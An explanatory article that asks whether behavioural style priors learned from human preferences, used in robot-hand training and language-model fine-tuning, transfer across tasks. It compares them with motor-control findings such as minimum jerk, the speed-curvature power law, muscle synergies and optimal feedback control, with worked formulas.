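# Can a behavioural style learned from preferences carry over to new tasks, as regularities of human movement do?

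## What is a style prior, and why compare it with human movement?

A style prior is a learned score or probability distribution that favours one manner of acting, whatever the task. Engineers use style priors to make robots move more like people, and developers of language models use related methods to give their models a steady tone. For example, a simulated robot hand can learn to throw an object correctly and still end the throw with its fingers twisted around each other. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to correct this. They showed people two videos of the same task side by side and asked which hand moved more like a human one, with "not sure" as a third option. They then used the answers to train a network that scores any movement of the hand for human-likeness, and used the score to retrain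 the robot.

Viewers can judge only a limited number of tasks, so the score is much more useful if it transfers. This means that it improves behaviour on tasks it wasn't trained on, with an acceptable loss of task performance.

### How a robot can succeed and still move badly

The simulated hand learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a numerical score. A policy, usually a neural network, chooses an action based on the current situation. Each action receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards normally count for a little less, so the algorithm maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

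The task reward is the part of the score that measures whether the job got done, and it usually doesn't specify how. A designer can reward a humanoid robot's tennis return by where the ball lands, as Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FMP*, but this doesn't determine the robot's approach to the ball, backswing or follow-through. Any motion that lands the ball in the right place earns the same reward, including motions no player would make.

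Motor control researchers call this freedom redundancy, because the body has more ways to move than the task requires. A human arm has seven degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist, but the hand's position and orientation can be specified with only six numbers. In *Redundancy parameterization and inverse kinematics of 7-DOF revolute manipulators*, Elias and Wen (2023) describe how the extra degree of freedom lets the elbow swing around the line from shoulder to wrist, through a continuous range of postures, while the hand stays still. Anyone can try this by gripping a cup on a table and raising the elbow.

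The hand can also travel to the cup along infinitely many paths and at many speeds. Many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same arm position, because muscles overlap in their actions and a person can tense more of them than the posture needs. *Human arm redundancy* (Barliya, Krausz and colleagues, 2024) traces the puzzle of how the nervous system copes with this freedom to the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who called it the problem of excess degrees of freedom.

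A character can have a style only when more than one movement would complete its task. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trains animated characters in a physics simulator and separates what a character should do from how it should do it. In the paper, style means the general characteristics of a collection of example movements, not a single movement that the character has to copy. The characters can walk to the same target stealthily or like a zombie.

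### From choices between videos to a score

People can recognise human-like movement even though nobody has a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that relies on this kind of recognition. People compared clips one to two seconds long, a network learned to predict their choices, and a policy learned to earn a high score from the network. About an hour of human time was enough to teach simulated robots behaviours such as a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand.

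The network is a preference model, also called a reward model. It gives every behaviour a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, converts two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the network scores video A at 2 and video B at 1. The predicted chance that a viewer picks A is then 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2)), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made. If the viewer picks B, which the network gave a 27% chance, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

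Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win, whatever their absolute level. This matters for transfer because the viewers of the robot hands always compared two videos of the same task. Their answers therefore contain no direct information on whether a given catch is more human-like than a given turn of a bottle cap. Any consistency in the scores across tasks comes from using one network with the same inputs to produce them all.

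### Combining task and style

The usual way to apply a style score is to add it to the task reward:

r = r_task + α · r_style

The weight α sets how much the style score counts relative to the task reward. In an invented example, a twisted grip gets a task reward of 10.5 and a style score of 0.2, while a natural grip gets 10 and 0.8. With α = 0.5, the twisted grip has the higher total, 10.6 to 10.4. With α = 1, the natural grip does, 10.8 to 10.7. If both grips had the same task reward, any positive α would favour the natural one. So when a task has enough redundancy, following the style doesn't reduce the task reward. Otherwise it does, and a new task may have less redundancy than the old ones.

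Weights do not carry over automatically either. Adding a style score between 0 and 1 makes a large difference to a task reward of 5 but almost none to a task reward of 5,000. Ding and colleagues therefore multiply the style term by the average size of the task reward to keep the two in proportion. Peng and colleagues give each term a weight of 0.5 on all their tasks.

Adding the style score to the task reward is a convention, and Cheng and colleagues multiply them instead for some of their tasks. Apart from a factor that discourages jerky commands, their reward is r_task · (b + (1 − b) · r_style), where r_style is between 0 and 1. The floor b limits how much of the task reward bad style can remove. If b is 0.2, a robot that does the task perfectly but has a style score of 0 keeps a fifth of its reward, so it still has something to learn from early in training, when all its movements look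 wrong.

### Two meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means what one assumes before seeing the evidence. In this field it has two uses, and papers do not always specify which.

In the work on robot hands and animated characters, a prior is a term in the reward. Peng and colleagues call their style score a task-agnostic motion prior because it estimates how natural a movement is regardless of the goal. They trained a network to distinguish recorded motion clips from the simulated character's movements, and rewarded the character for movements that the network classified as recordings. Cheng and colleagues also learn from recorded motion. The score for robot hands is used the same way in training, but it is learned from people's preferences.

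Elsewhere a prior is a probability distribution over actions, written π₀, and training keeps the policy π close to it. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use such distributions for simulated bodies. The algorithm maximises reward minus a penalty for the distance between π and π₀. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions that the policy takes, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. For language models, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

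π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is a piece of text, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, and π₀ gives the curt answer a probability of 80% and the warm one 20%. The reward is 0 for curt and 1 for warm. The best policy answers warmly 40% of the time with β = 1, and 93% of the time with the weaker penalty β = 0.25.

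The two kinds of prior are closely related. Korbak and colleagues show that the KL penalty can be included in the reward, which becomes r + β(log π₀ − log π). The term log π₀ then acts as a style score, with β in place of α. The remaining term, −log π, rewards the policy for keeping its behaviour varied. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output scores highest, and a language model trained that way loses its fluency and diversity.

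A large enough task reward can always outweigh a style score that has an upper limit, but no reward can make an action possible if π₀ gives it zero probability, because the formula multiplies by zero. A distribution learned on a narrow set of tasks can therefore rule out a movement that a new task needs.

Language models are normally trained with both kinds of prior at once, with a preference model supplying the reward and a KL penalty keeping the model near its starting point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style. He gives an example of output from a model before this stage, which is comparable to a movement with twisted fingers. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name but continued with text about the governor of Florida,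 an internet gambling act and the weekday on which 2009 began.

People usually call a trained style the model's character when it is meant to show in every kind of answer, as warmth might. The comparison with robot hands is inexact in one respect, because Ding and colleagues asked specifically about human-likeness and kept the task reward separate, whereas people who compare two texts usually say which they prefer overall. That combines correctness and manner in a single score, which makes it harder to tell afterwards which of them carried over to a new task.

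### The assumption behind a universal style

Ding and colleagues trained one preference model for all their tasks. They argue that human-likeness should be task-agnostic because it approximates a set of general principles: spend little energy, keep friction low, and stay within the limits of the joints. These principles don't depend on whether the object is a bottle cap or a ball. The researchers also built this assumption into the network, whose inputs are the hand's joint positions and motor commands over about a third of a second, with nothing about the object or the goal.

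The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a principle that holds across tasks can still require different movements in different tasks. Someone who wants to save effort keeps the elbow low when lifting a cup from a table but raises it to reach over a barrier. A preference model trained only on cup-lifting could learn either to save effort or to keep the elbow low. Both would fit the viewers' choices equally well, but only the first would help with reaching over the barrier.

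Animators have also found that general principles of natural movement need adjusting to fit particular tasks. Peng and colleagues write that symmetry, stability and low effort all make simulated characters look more realistic, but that designers have to balance them against one another and may have to rebalance them for each task.

### What human movement can add

People are the only system known to move in a human-like way on nearly any task, and researchers have measured their movement for decades. Tirumala and colleagues use human behaviour to illustrate what a prior should capture, since people walk and handle objects in similar ways across many situations and goals. This regularity is surprising because the body can move in so many ways. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of how the brain controls movement, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) note that reaching movements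 are very similar across attempts and across people.

However, that is consistency within a task, and transfer needs consistency between tasks. *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination*, which studies fine work with two hands, states that people show very consistent patterns when they repeat a task, but that each task may need its own coordination of muscles and joints.

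Whether human movement stays the same across tasks depends on which of three levels one looks at. The first is the visible pattern, such as the hand slowing down where its path bends sharply. The second is the number that describes the pattern, such as the exponent p if speed grows as R^p, where R is the radius of the bend. The third and deepest is the cost function, the quantity that the movement is assumed to minimise. Researchers have proposed several for the arm, including the jerkiness of the hand's path, the rate of change of the joint torques, and the variance of the movement.

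One level can stay the same across tasks while another changes. The hand might slow down in every curve while p changes with the shape it draws, so the pattern would be general but the value of p would not. In the reach over the barrier, the cost function stays the same but the pattern changes. Conversely, two cost functions may predict nearly the same path for a simple reach but different paths for a harder one. No single cost function has yet accounted for a large repertoire of movements, and Almani and colleagues count finding one among the challenges of their field.

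Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, whereas theories of motor control minimise a cost, so a style score is in effect a cost function with its sign reversed. The assumption about robot hands therefore requires the preference model to have recovered something like the costs behind human movement. But the viewers judged the visible pattern of movement. Videos do not show energy or friction, and the network does not receive them as inputs either. Its inputs do show directly when a joint is close to its limit, but it has to infer effort from how the fingers move, and it learned to do so only on the tasks in its training set.

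## Which patterns of human movement hold across tasks?

The simplest movements to compare are reaches from one point to another. In *Spatial control of arm movements*, Morasso (1981) asked people to point at a series of visual targets while a device limited them to moving the shoulder and elbow. The joint angles changed in very different ways from one reach to the next, but the hand always followed a roughly straight path, and its speed rose to a single peak and fell again in a bell-shaped curve. Morasso proposed that the brain plans these movements as paths of the hand through space.

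Whether two reaches looked alike therefore depended on where one measured them. This is a problem for a style score that takes joint positions as input, such as Ding and colleagues' score for robot hands. The network that computes such a score has to find the shared pattern behind joint movements that differ from task to task.

### The minimum-jerk model

Flash and Hogan (1985) showed that a single cost function could account for both the straight path and the bell. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a movement with little jerk is smooth. Their minimum-jerk model assumes that the hand moves so as to minimise the total squared jerk over the duration T of the movement:

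C = ∫₀ᵀ [(d³x/dt³)² + (d³y/dt³)²] dt

Here x and y are the coordinates of the hand. The calculus of variations shows that the best x(t) is a polynomial of degree five, which has six coefficients. If the hand starts and stops at rest, its position, speed and acceleration at the two ends provide exactly six conditions, so there is only one solution. For a reach of length D, the distance covered by time t is

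s(t) = D · (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), where τ = t/T

Both coordinates follow this same curve, so the path is straight. Differentiating gives the speed:

v(t) = (D/T) · 30τ²(1 − τ)²

A 30 cm reach that lasts 0.6 seconds has a mean speed of 0.5 m/s. At the halfway point, τ is 0.5 and the factor 30τ²(1 − τ)² equals 1.875, so the hand reaches its peak speed of about 0.94 m/s. A quarter of the way through, at 0.15 seconds, the hand has covered 3.1 cm and is moving at 0.53 m/s. It has the same speed at 0.45 seconds because the speed curve is symmetrical.

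The peak speed is 1.875 times the mean speed for every distance and duration. A reach of 10 cm in 0.4 seconds has a mean speed of 0.25 m/s and a peak of 0.47 m/s, and its graph is a rescaled copy of the first. This is a strong form of consistency across tasks, but it covers only the shape of the movement, because the model takes the end points and duration as inputs.

People tend to take nearly the same time over small and large versions of a movement, which researchers call isochrony. In *Movement Timing and Invariance Arise from Several Geometries*, Bennequin, Fuchs and colleagues (2009) counted isochrony among the most prominent features of human movement, but noted that how the brain selects a duration was still unknown. Some people still habitually move faster than others.

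### Slowing down in curves

Drawing, writing and much everyday work with the hands involve curved paths. The psychologists Binet and Courtier reported in 1893 that a tight arc takes longer to draw than a shallow arc of equal length, as Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, recount. It took ninety years for anyone to put this into a formula. Lacquaniti, Terzuolo and Viviani (1983), in *The law relating the kinematic and figural aspects of drawing movements*, found that

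v = k · κ^(−1/3)

where v is the speed of the pen, κ is the curvature of the path and k is a constant called the gain. Curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the path at that point. If R grows from 1 cm to 8 cm, the speed doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The relation goes by two names, the one-third power law and the two-thirds power law, because the speed at which the pen changes direction (in radians per second) varies with κ^(2/3).

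Only four men took part, but they did many kinds of drawing. They followed the inner edge of an irregular template at three tempos, traced ovals made of circular arcs, drew ellipses with and without a template, and scribbled freely. The law fitted nearly all of these movements. The main exception was the flatter parts of the ellipses drawn with templates. Lacquaniti and colleagues regarded the scribbles as the strongest confirmation because nothing constrained the movement.

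The gain k was less stable than the exponent. When a man drew an ellipse that shrank with each turn, each loop obeyed the power law separately, but k was larger for the larger loops. In a figure eight with one large and one small loop, this effect and the power law together kept the pen's average turning rates in the two loops within 20% of each other. The loops therefore took about the same time, which is another example of isochrony.

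Researchers have since reported the law for three-dimensional drawing, foot movements, the paths people walk, and eye movements that follow a moving target. Fraser and colleagues also list drawing by monkeys and crawling by fly larvae and bumblebees. The tongue is a particularly useful case because it has no skeleton. In *The speed-curvature power law in tongue movements of repetitive speech*, Kuberski and Gafos (2019) recorded nine people repeating the syllables "ta" and "ka" at eight rates, from 30 to 570 beats a minute. Across about 25,000 movements, the tongue also slowed where its path curved more sharply. So an explanation that relies on the joints of the arm can't cover all the evidence.

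The law also affects what people see. Kuberski and Gafos cite experiments in which motion that broke the law looked to viewers as if it followed the law more closely than it did. People who judge videos for human-likeness may therefore respond to the relation between speed and curvature without knowing about it.

### How the exponent changes with the shape

Most early experiments used ellipses or similar shapes, which made the exponent look more constant than it is. Huh and Sejnowski (2015), in *Spectrum of power laws for curved hand movements*, worked out what minimum jerk predicts for other shapes. In their version of the problem, the path is fixed and only the speed along it can vary.

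They described a path by how often its curvature rises and falls in one full turn of 360 degrees. This number is the angular frequency, ν. An ellipse has two sharp ends, so its angular frequency is 2. A rounded square has four corners, so its angular frequency is 4. In a spiral the curvature changes very slowly, and ν is close to 0. For shapes in which the logarithm of the curvature follows a sine wave with a single frequency, the model predicts approximately v = k · κ^(−β), with

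β(ν) = (2/3) · (1 + ν²/2) / (1 + ν² + ν⁴/15)

For the ellipse, ν² is 4 and ν⁴ is 16, so β = (2/3) · 3/6.067, or 0.330, which is almost exactly the classical one-third. The spiral in the experiment had a frequency of 2/33, for which the formula gives 0.665. For the rounded square, β is (2/3) · 9/34.07, or 0.176.

When curvature increases eightfold, the predicted speed falls to a quarter of its original value on a spiral, about half on an ellipse, and only about 70% on a rounded square. The drop depends on the shape because every change of speed adds jerk. The hand can adjust its speed gradually over several turns of a spiral, but on a square it would have to brake and accelerate four times in each turn, so a more even speed is smoother overall.

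Huh and Sejnowski tested the formula, which has no adjustable parameters, by having people draw the shapes on a tablet. The exponent for spirals averaged 0.697 across eight people, far from one-third, and the exponents for the other shapes fell as frequency increased, as predicted.

A later experiment supports the trend but not all of the numbers. In *The relationship between speed and curvature differs in autistic and non-autistic tracing* (2026), Cook, Fraser and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to trace seven of these shapes. In both groups, the exponent was generally lower for shapes with a higher frequency, though speed depended more strongly on curvature in the autistic group, whose average exponent was 0.46, against 0.42 in the non-autistic group. The table compares the formula with one person's drawings from the 2015 experiment and with the non-autistic group's averages,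 calculated from the estimates that Cook and colleagues published.

| Shape | Angular frequency | Formula | One person, Huh and Sejnowski | Non-autistic adults, Cook and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 2/33 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Double-nested loops | 2/5 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Single-nested loops | 4/5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Petals | 4/3 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Ellipse | 2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
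| Rounded triangle | 3 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Rounded square | 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The discrepancy is largest for the spiral, where the newer average of 0.86 is above 2/3, the highest value the formula can produce. Minimum jerk therefore predicts the general direction well, but its exact exponents fit one experiment better than the other.

Most real movements combine several frequencies. In the shrinking ellipse, the pen's speed follows an exponent near one-third within each loop and near two-thirds from loop to loop. Lacquaniti and colleagues had described the difference between loops as a change in the gain k. Huh and Sejnowski explain the whole movement, including this difference, with one formula that splits the curvature into its component frequencies and applies the right exponent to each. This formula accounted for more of the variation in speed than a fixed exponent of one-third,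 and it also worked for free doodles. The calculation requires some knowledge of the path ahead, about one radian (57 degrees) of turning.

### Other things that change the exponent

The exponent depends on the task as well as the shape. In *Planning and drawing complex shapes*, Flanders, Mrotek and Gielen (2005) found different exponents for the same shape depending on whether people tracked a moving target, traced the shape or drew it from memory. In *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories*, Tyler et al. (2025) had people make complex drawings from memory without seeing their hand. Speed depended more steeply on curvature than the one-third law predicts, but levelled off in shallow curves.

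How well the law fits also depends on tempo and size. Fraser and colleagues cite one experiment in which it fitted ellipses well only when people drew them faster than about one cycle per second, and another in which ellipses drawn at a comfortable pace did not always follow it. According to *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*, Schaal and Sternad found that the exponent deviated by 30 to 40% for large ellipses.

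The exponent also varies between body parts and species. For the tongue, Kuberski and Gafos found values of 0.40 to 0.48 in their pooled data, and the value changed with speech rate. Fraser and colleagues report about one-quarter for fly larvae and two-thirds for the tip of an elephant's trunk, although researchers had presented both as examples of the same law.

Differences in path shape might explain some of this. Fraser and colleagues suggest that elephants may move their trunks along segments of spirals, for which the expected exponent is two-thirds. A larva's exponent of one-quarter would fit a path with an angular frequency a little below 3. But a suitable mixture of shapes can yield any exponent between 0 and two-thirds, so these explanations count as evidence only if someone measures the shape of the path first and then predicts the exponent from it.

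Bennequin and colleagues approached the variation differently, treating the timing of a movement as a mixture of three rules. Under the first, speed is constant. Under the second, the equi-affine rule, speed follows the one-third law with a constant gain. Under the third, the full affine rule, speed follows the same law, but the gain adjusts so that every ellipse takes the same time whatever its size. The equi-affine rule had the most influence in both drawing and walking, followed by the full affine rule in drawing and constant speed in walking.

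*Affine invariance of human hand movements* (Pham and Bennequin, 2012) directly tested whether timing carries over between movements of similar shape. Four people scribbled with a fingertip on a large sheet of paper, and the researchers compared 10,800 pairs of short segments from the recordings. For each pair, they stretched, sheared and rotated the first path to match the second as closely as possible. They then applied the first segment's timing to the second and compared the result with how the person had actually moved along it.

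The transferred timing fitted better when the two paths were more alike. In 792 pairs with closely matching paths at normal speed, its average error was 4.5%, compared with 5.2% for a prediction of constant speed. Timing does carry over between similar shapes, but it was only slightly more accurate than that very crude prediction. The segments lasted only about half a second on average, and all came from the same kind of task.

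### Is the law a product of the analysis?

Some researchers doubt that the power law reveals anything about how people move. Marken and Shaffer (2017), in *The power law of movement*, argue that it follows from the way speed and curvature are defined. For any path in a plane,

κ = q / v³, where q = |x′y″ − x″y′|

The marks stand for first and second derivatives with respect to time. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

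log v = (1/3) log q − (1/3) log κ

The exponent −1/3 thus appears in the equation relating speed v to curvature κ for every movement. Researchers normally fit a straight line to log v against log κ and leave q out. The line's slope is −1/3 whenever log q is uncorrelated with log κ, whatever produced the movement.

The algebra is correct, but it does not determine how q behaves. If someone traced an ellipse at constant speed, q would be proportional to κ and the fitted exponent would be 0. So it is a fact about people that q stays roughly constant when they draw ellipses quickly. Fraser and colleagues recount that defenders of the law also pointed to spirals and larvae, for which the exponent takes other values. Those values could not occur if the definitions alone forced the exponent to be one-third.

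In *The power law as behavioral illusion*, Marken and Shaffer (2018) replied to their critics and maintained that researchers can learn nothing from the power law about the mechanism behind the movement. This claim is narrower and harder to dismiss. The pattern may be enough for a designer who only wants a robot's drawing to look human, but predicting how the pattern will change in a new task is harder without knowing the mechanism.

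A separate problem is that noise and smoothing can make constant-speed movement appear to follow the two-thirds power law. Fraser and colleagues report that Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues, in *Noise and the two-thirds power law*, simulated ellipses at constant speed, for which the correct exponent is 0, and added random errors of about 2 mm to the positions. The standard analysis returned roughly one-third. Even completely random points appeared to obey the law. Schaal and Sternad also obtained one-third from a constant-speed ellipse without noise, after applying a common type of smoothing filter.

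Fraser and colleagues reproduced both artefacts. They then replaced the filter with one that smooths and differentiates in a single step, and fitted the power law to the original values instead of their logarithms. These changes removed the false exponent of one-third but did not recover the correct value of 0. In real ellipses drawn by 14 people who had practised with a metronome, the exponent was within 10% of one-third with both the old and new methods.

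The law for quickly drawn ellipses therefore looks sound, but older reports on other movements need reanalysis. Fraser and colleagues had not yet applied their methods to freehand drawing or to the full range of shapes. Still, a bias towards one-third would make the exponents for different shapes more alike, so it is unlikely to explain why the exponents for spirals and squares differ so much.

The cause could also lie in the body rather than in the brain's plans. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, a robot arm followed a target that moved around an ellipse at constant speed. The arm kept up at low speeds, but at the highest speed, 0.83 cycles per second, it lagged and smoothed the motion. Its path then followed a power law with an exponent near one-third, which nobody had programmed into it. Huh and Sejnowski doubt that smoothing by the muscles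 can explain everything, because a filter that acts over a fixed time is unlikely to produce different exponents for different shapes.

### Muscles and joints that act together

Joint angles and muscle activity also have regularities. A synergy is a group of muscles or joints that tend to act together. Lacquaniti and Soechting (1982) studied people who reached forward to grasp a target at different orientations. The relation between the elbow and shoulder angles was the same from trial to trial, at every speed, and whether or not the wrist had to rotate, but the timing of the wrist varied greatly.

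For muscles, researchers usually write a synergy as a list of numbers, one for each muscle. The activity m of all the muscles is then a weighted sum:

m = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …

The lists w₁, w₂ and so on stay fixed, while the weights c₁, c₂ and so on change from moment to moment and from task to task. In an invented example with three muscles, let w₁ be (1, 0.5, 0) and w₂ be (0, 0.5, 1). Weights of 2 and 1 give muscle activity of (2, 1.5, 1), and weights of 1 and 2 give (1, 1.5, 2). Two numbers control three muscles, but some patterns, such as (0, 1, 0), cannot be produced because the second muscle's activity is always half the sum of the other two.

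d'Avella and Bizzi (2005), in *Shared and specific muscle synergies in natural motor behaviors*, examined whether the same lists serve different behaviours. They recorded 13 muscles in the hind legs of frogs that were free to jump, swim and walk, and used a computer to find the synergies that best reproduced the recordings. Some synergies appeared in more than one behaviour, and others were specific to one. Neither a single common set nor a separate set for each behaviour described the data as well as this mixture.

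The subjects were frogs, and the method finds groupings in the data but does not show that the nervous system stores them. Similar groupings could also arise from the body's mechanics, or if the brain mainly corrects errors that affect the task, as the theory of optimal feedback control holds.

Human hands show a comparable division, and this evidence bears more directly on robot hands. Santello, Flanders and Soechting (1998), in *Postural hand synergies for tool use*, asked people to shape their right hand as if to grasp and use 57 familiar objects. They measured 15 joint angles and used principal component analysis to find the combinations that accounted for most of the variation in posture. The first two accounted for more than 80%. Roughly, the grasps differed mostly in how far the whole hand opened or closed and how the fingers bent.

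Santello and colleagues found that the smaller components, which accounted for the other 20% of the variation, carried information about which object the person had in mind. *Unexpected complexity of everyday manual behaviors* (Yan, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) compared grasping with signing in American Sign Language. A limited number of components again described most of the variation. The small remaining components had a consistent structure that depended on the task, which suggests that people control them deliberately.

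A model that learns a general style from hand movements but keeps only the largest components can reproduce most of the variation and still lose the details that distinguish one grasp from another. Those details may determine whether the hand can use the object at all, so the percentage of variation a model explains is a poor guide to how well it will work on a new task.

| Regularity | What stays fixed | What changes with the task |
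|---|---|---|
| Reaching between two points | Roughly straight hand path and a single peak in speed | Joint angles, distance and duration |
| Isochrony | Small and large versions take nearly the same time | The duration itself, and how strong the tendency is |
| Speed and curvature | The hand slows where the path bends more sharply | The exponent (predicted: 0.67 for a spiral, 0.33 for an ellipse, 0.18 for a rounded square) and the gain |
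| Timing rules in drawing and walking | The equi-affine rule has the most influence | The second most important rule: full affine in drawing, constant speed in walking |
| Reaching to grasp | The relation between elbow and shoulder angles | The timing of the wrist |
| Muscle synergies in frogs | Some synergies recur across behaviours | The weights, and further synergies specific to one behaviour |
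| Hand postures | A few large components describe most of the variation | The weights, and small components that carry details of the object or task |

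## Does one cost function explain many movements?

Minimum jerk accounts for much of how drawing speed changes with the shape of the path, so a fixed cost function can explain a pattern that varies. But the model doesn't explain what people gain from low jerk, or how the brain could measure jerk and add it up over a movement.

### Smoothness as a by-product of accuracy

Harris and Wolpert (1998) proposed that people move smoothly because moving smoothly makes them accurate. The commands that nerve cells send to muscles have signal-dependent noise, meaning that stronger commands are noisier. The standard deviation of a motor neuron's firing rate is about 10 to 25% of its mean.

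Suppose a movement needs a total push of 10 units, and every command has a random error with a standard deviation of 20%. A single push of 10 has a standard deviation of 2. Two pushes of 5 have standard deviations of 1 each, and because their errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. Spreading the command over time therefore reduces the error, and a command without sudden peaks produces a smooth movement. If the noise were the same for weak and strong commands, moving as fast as possible would be most accurate, because errors would have less time to build up.

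The minimum-variance model takes the duration of the movement as given and finds the commands that make the final position least variable. For a simple linear model of the body, the variance of the final position is

V = k · Σ gᵢ² uᵢ²

where uᵢ is the command at step i, gᵢ is its effect on the final position, and k sets the level of noise.

Harris and Wolpert minimised this variance for the eye and the arm, changing only the model of the body. For the eye, the predicted speed curve was symmetrical for small jumps of gaze, but large jumps took longer to slow down than to speed up, as they do in people. For the arm, the model predicted the familiar bell-shaped speed curve, and halving or doubling the arm's inertia hardly changed it. When the simulated arm drew ellipses, its speed grew as the radius of curvature to the power 0.32, close to the classical value of one-third.

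The model also explains why people take longer to hit small targets. According to Fitts's law, the duration of an aimed movement is a + b · log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance, W is the width of the target, and a and b are constants. Halving the width therefore adds as much time as doubling the distance. In the model, the end point must vary less when the target is smaller, which requires weaker commands and a slower movement.

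This is strong evidence that one cost can serve many movements, because variance has no weights that a researcher could readjust for each task. People can also notice where a movement ends and learn from the error, while it is harder to imagine them noticing jerk and learning from it. However, the model fixes all the commands in advance, so it can't explain how people correct a movement already under way.

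### Optimal feedback control

In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, Todorov and Jordan (2002) replaced the planned movement with a rule for responding to whatever happens. The best rule depends on the task, the body and the noise, and applying it produces the movement.

The rule needs to know the state x of the body, which includes positions and velocities. The senses are noisy and late (by 50 milliseconds in some of the simulations), so the controller works with an estimate x̂. Todorov and Jordan write the sensory signal as y = Hx plus noise. Leaving aside the delay, the controller updates its estimate at each step t:

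x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + B uₜ + Kₜ (yₜ − H x̂ₜ)

The first two terms predict the next state from the current one and the command u. The last term corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected sensory signals, weighted by Kₜ.

The cost at each step combines task error and effort:

xₜᵀ Qₜ xₜ + uₜᵀ R uₜ

The matrix Qₜ defines the task by specifying which errors matter and when. R sets the price of effort. The controller then calculates its command from the estimate:

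uₜ = −Lₜ x̂ₜ

The numbers in Lₜ are the feedback gains, which determine how strongly the controller responds to each kind of deviation. We find them by working backwards from the end of the movement and calculating the optimal cost-to-go, which is the lowest total remaining cost from each state.

### Correcting only the errors that matter

A task with two effectors, such as two fingers pressing together, shows what these gains do. Suppose their outputs x₁ and x₂ must add up to 2. The cheapest plan is for each to produce 1, but noise pushes them away from it. The controller can then make one correction to each, c₁ and c₂, at the cost

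(x₁ + c₁ + x₂ + c₂ − 2)² + r(c₁² + c₂²)

where r is the price of effort. If s is the error in the sum, x₁ + x₂ − 2, setting the derivatives to zero gives

c₁ = c₂ = −s / (2 + r)

Only s appears in the solution. The difference between x₁ and x₂ has a gain of zero. With r = 0.5, the corrections are:

| x₁ and x₂ after noise | Error in the sum | Correction to each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.08 | 1.02 and 1.02 |
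| 1.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| 1.3 and 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.08 | 1.22 and 0.82 |

In the last row, x₂ was already below its planned value, and the controller lowers it further because this reduces the error in the sum. Over many attempts, the corrections shrink the errors in the sum to a fifth of their original size and leave the difference as variable as before. The two effectors would appear to act together, although the cost function does not require them to.

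A controller designed to return each effector to 1 would do worse. In the second row, it would lower x₁ and raise x₂ by 0.067 each, which takes effort and doesn't improve the sum. If these corrections had 20% noise, they would also add a random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.019, to a sum that had no error before.

*A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, a companion paper by Todorov and Jordan, generalises this result. They call a deviation redundant if it leaves the optimal cost-to-go unchanged, and they show mathematically that, for a broad class of systems, the best controller does not correct small redundant deviations. In their simulations of 100 randomly generated control problems, the more a deviation increased this cost, the more strongly the controller tended to correct it.

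The same principle can produce opposite patterns in two tasks. Todorov and Jordan simulated two masses moving along a line. In one task, the masses started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but the meeting point varied widely. In the other task, the midpoint between the masses had to end at zero, and it did so reliably while the distance between them varied. A style score trained on the first task to favour masses that stop close together would penalise harmless variation in the second.

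### Evidence from people

Human movements show the same selective control. When people aimed a laser pistol, their joint angles varied much more in combinations that left the aim unchanged than in combinations that moved it (Scholz, Schöner and Latash, 2000).

Todorov and Jordan also tested a prediction about movements through a series of targets. In the simulation, the path varied least at the targets, and making one target smaller reduced the variation there. They report that their experiment with people closely matched this effect. They also cite experiments in which people responded to a disturbance by restoring the result of the movement without returning to their usual path. These findings count against a controller that follows a fixed path, because it would cancel every deviation from that path.

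However, they don't show that the brain solves the full optimisation problem. Guigon (2021), in *A computational theory for the production of limb movements*, points to simulations in which a simpler controller that ignored the statistics of the noise produced the same patterns of variability. Signal-dependent noise and a good estimate of the body's state were enough to produce them.

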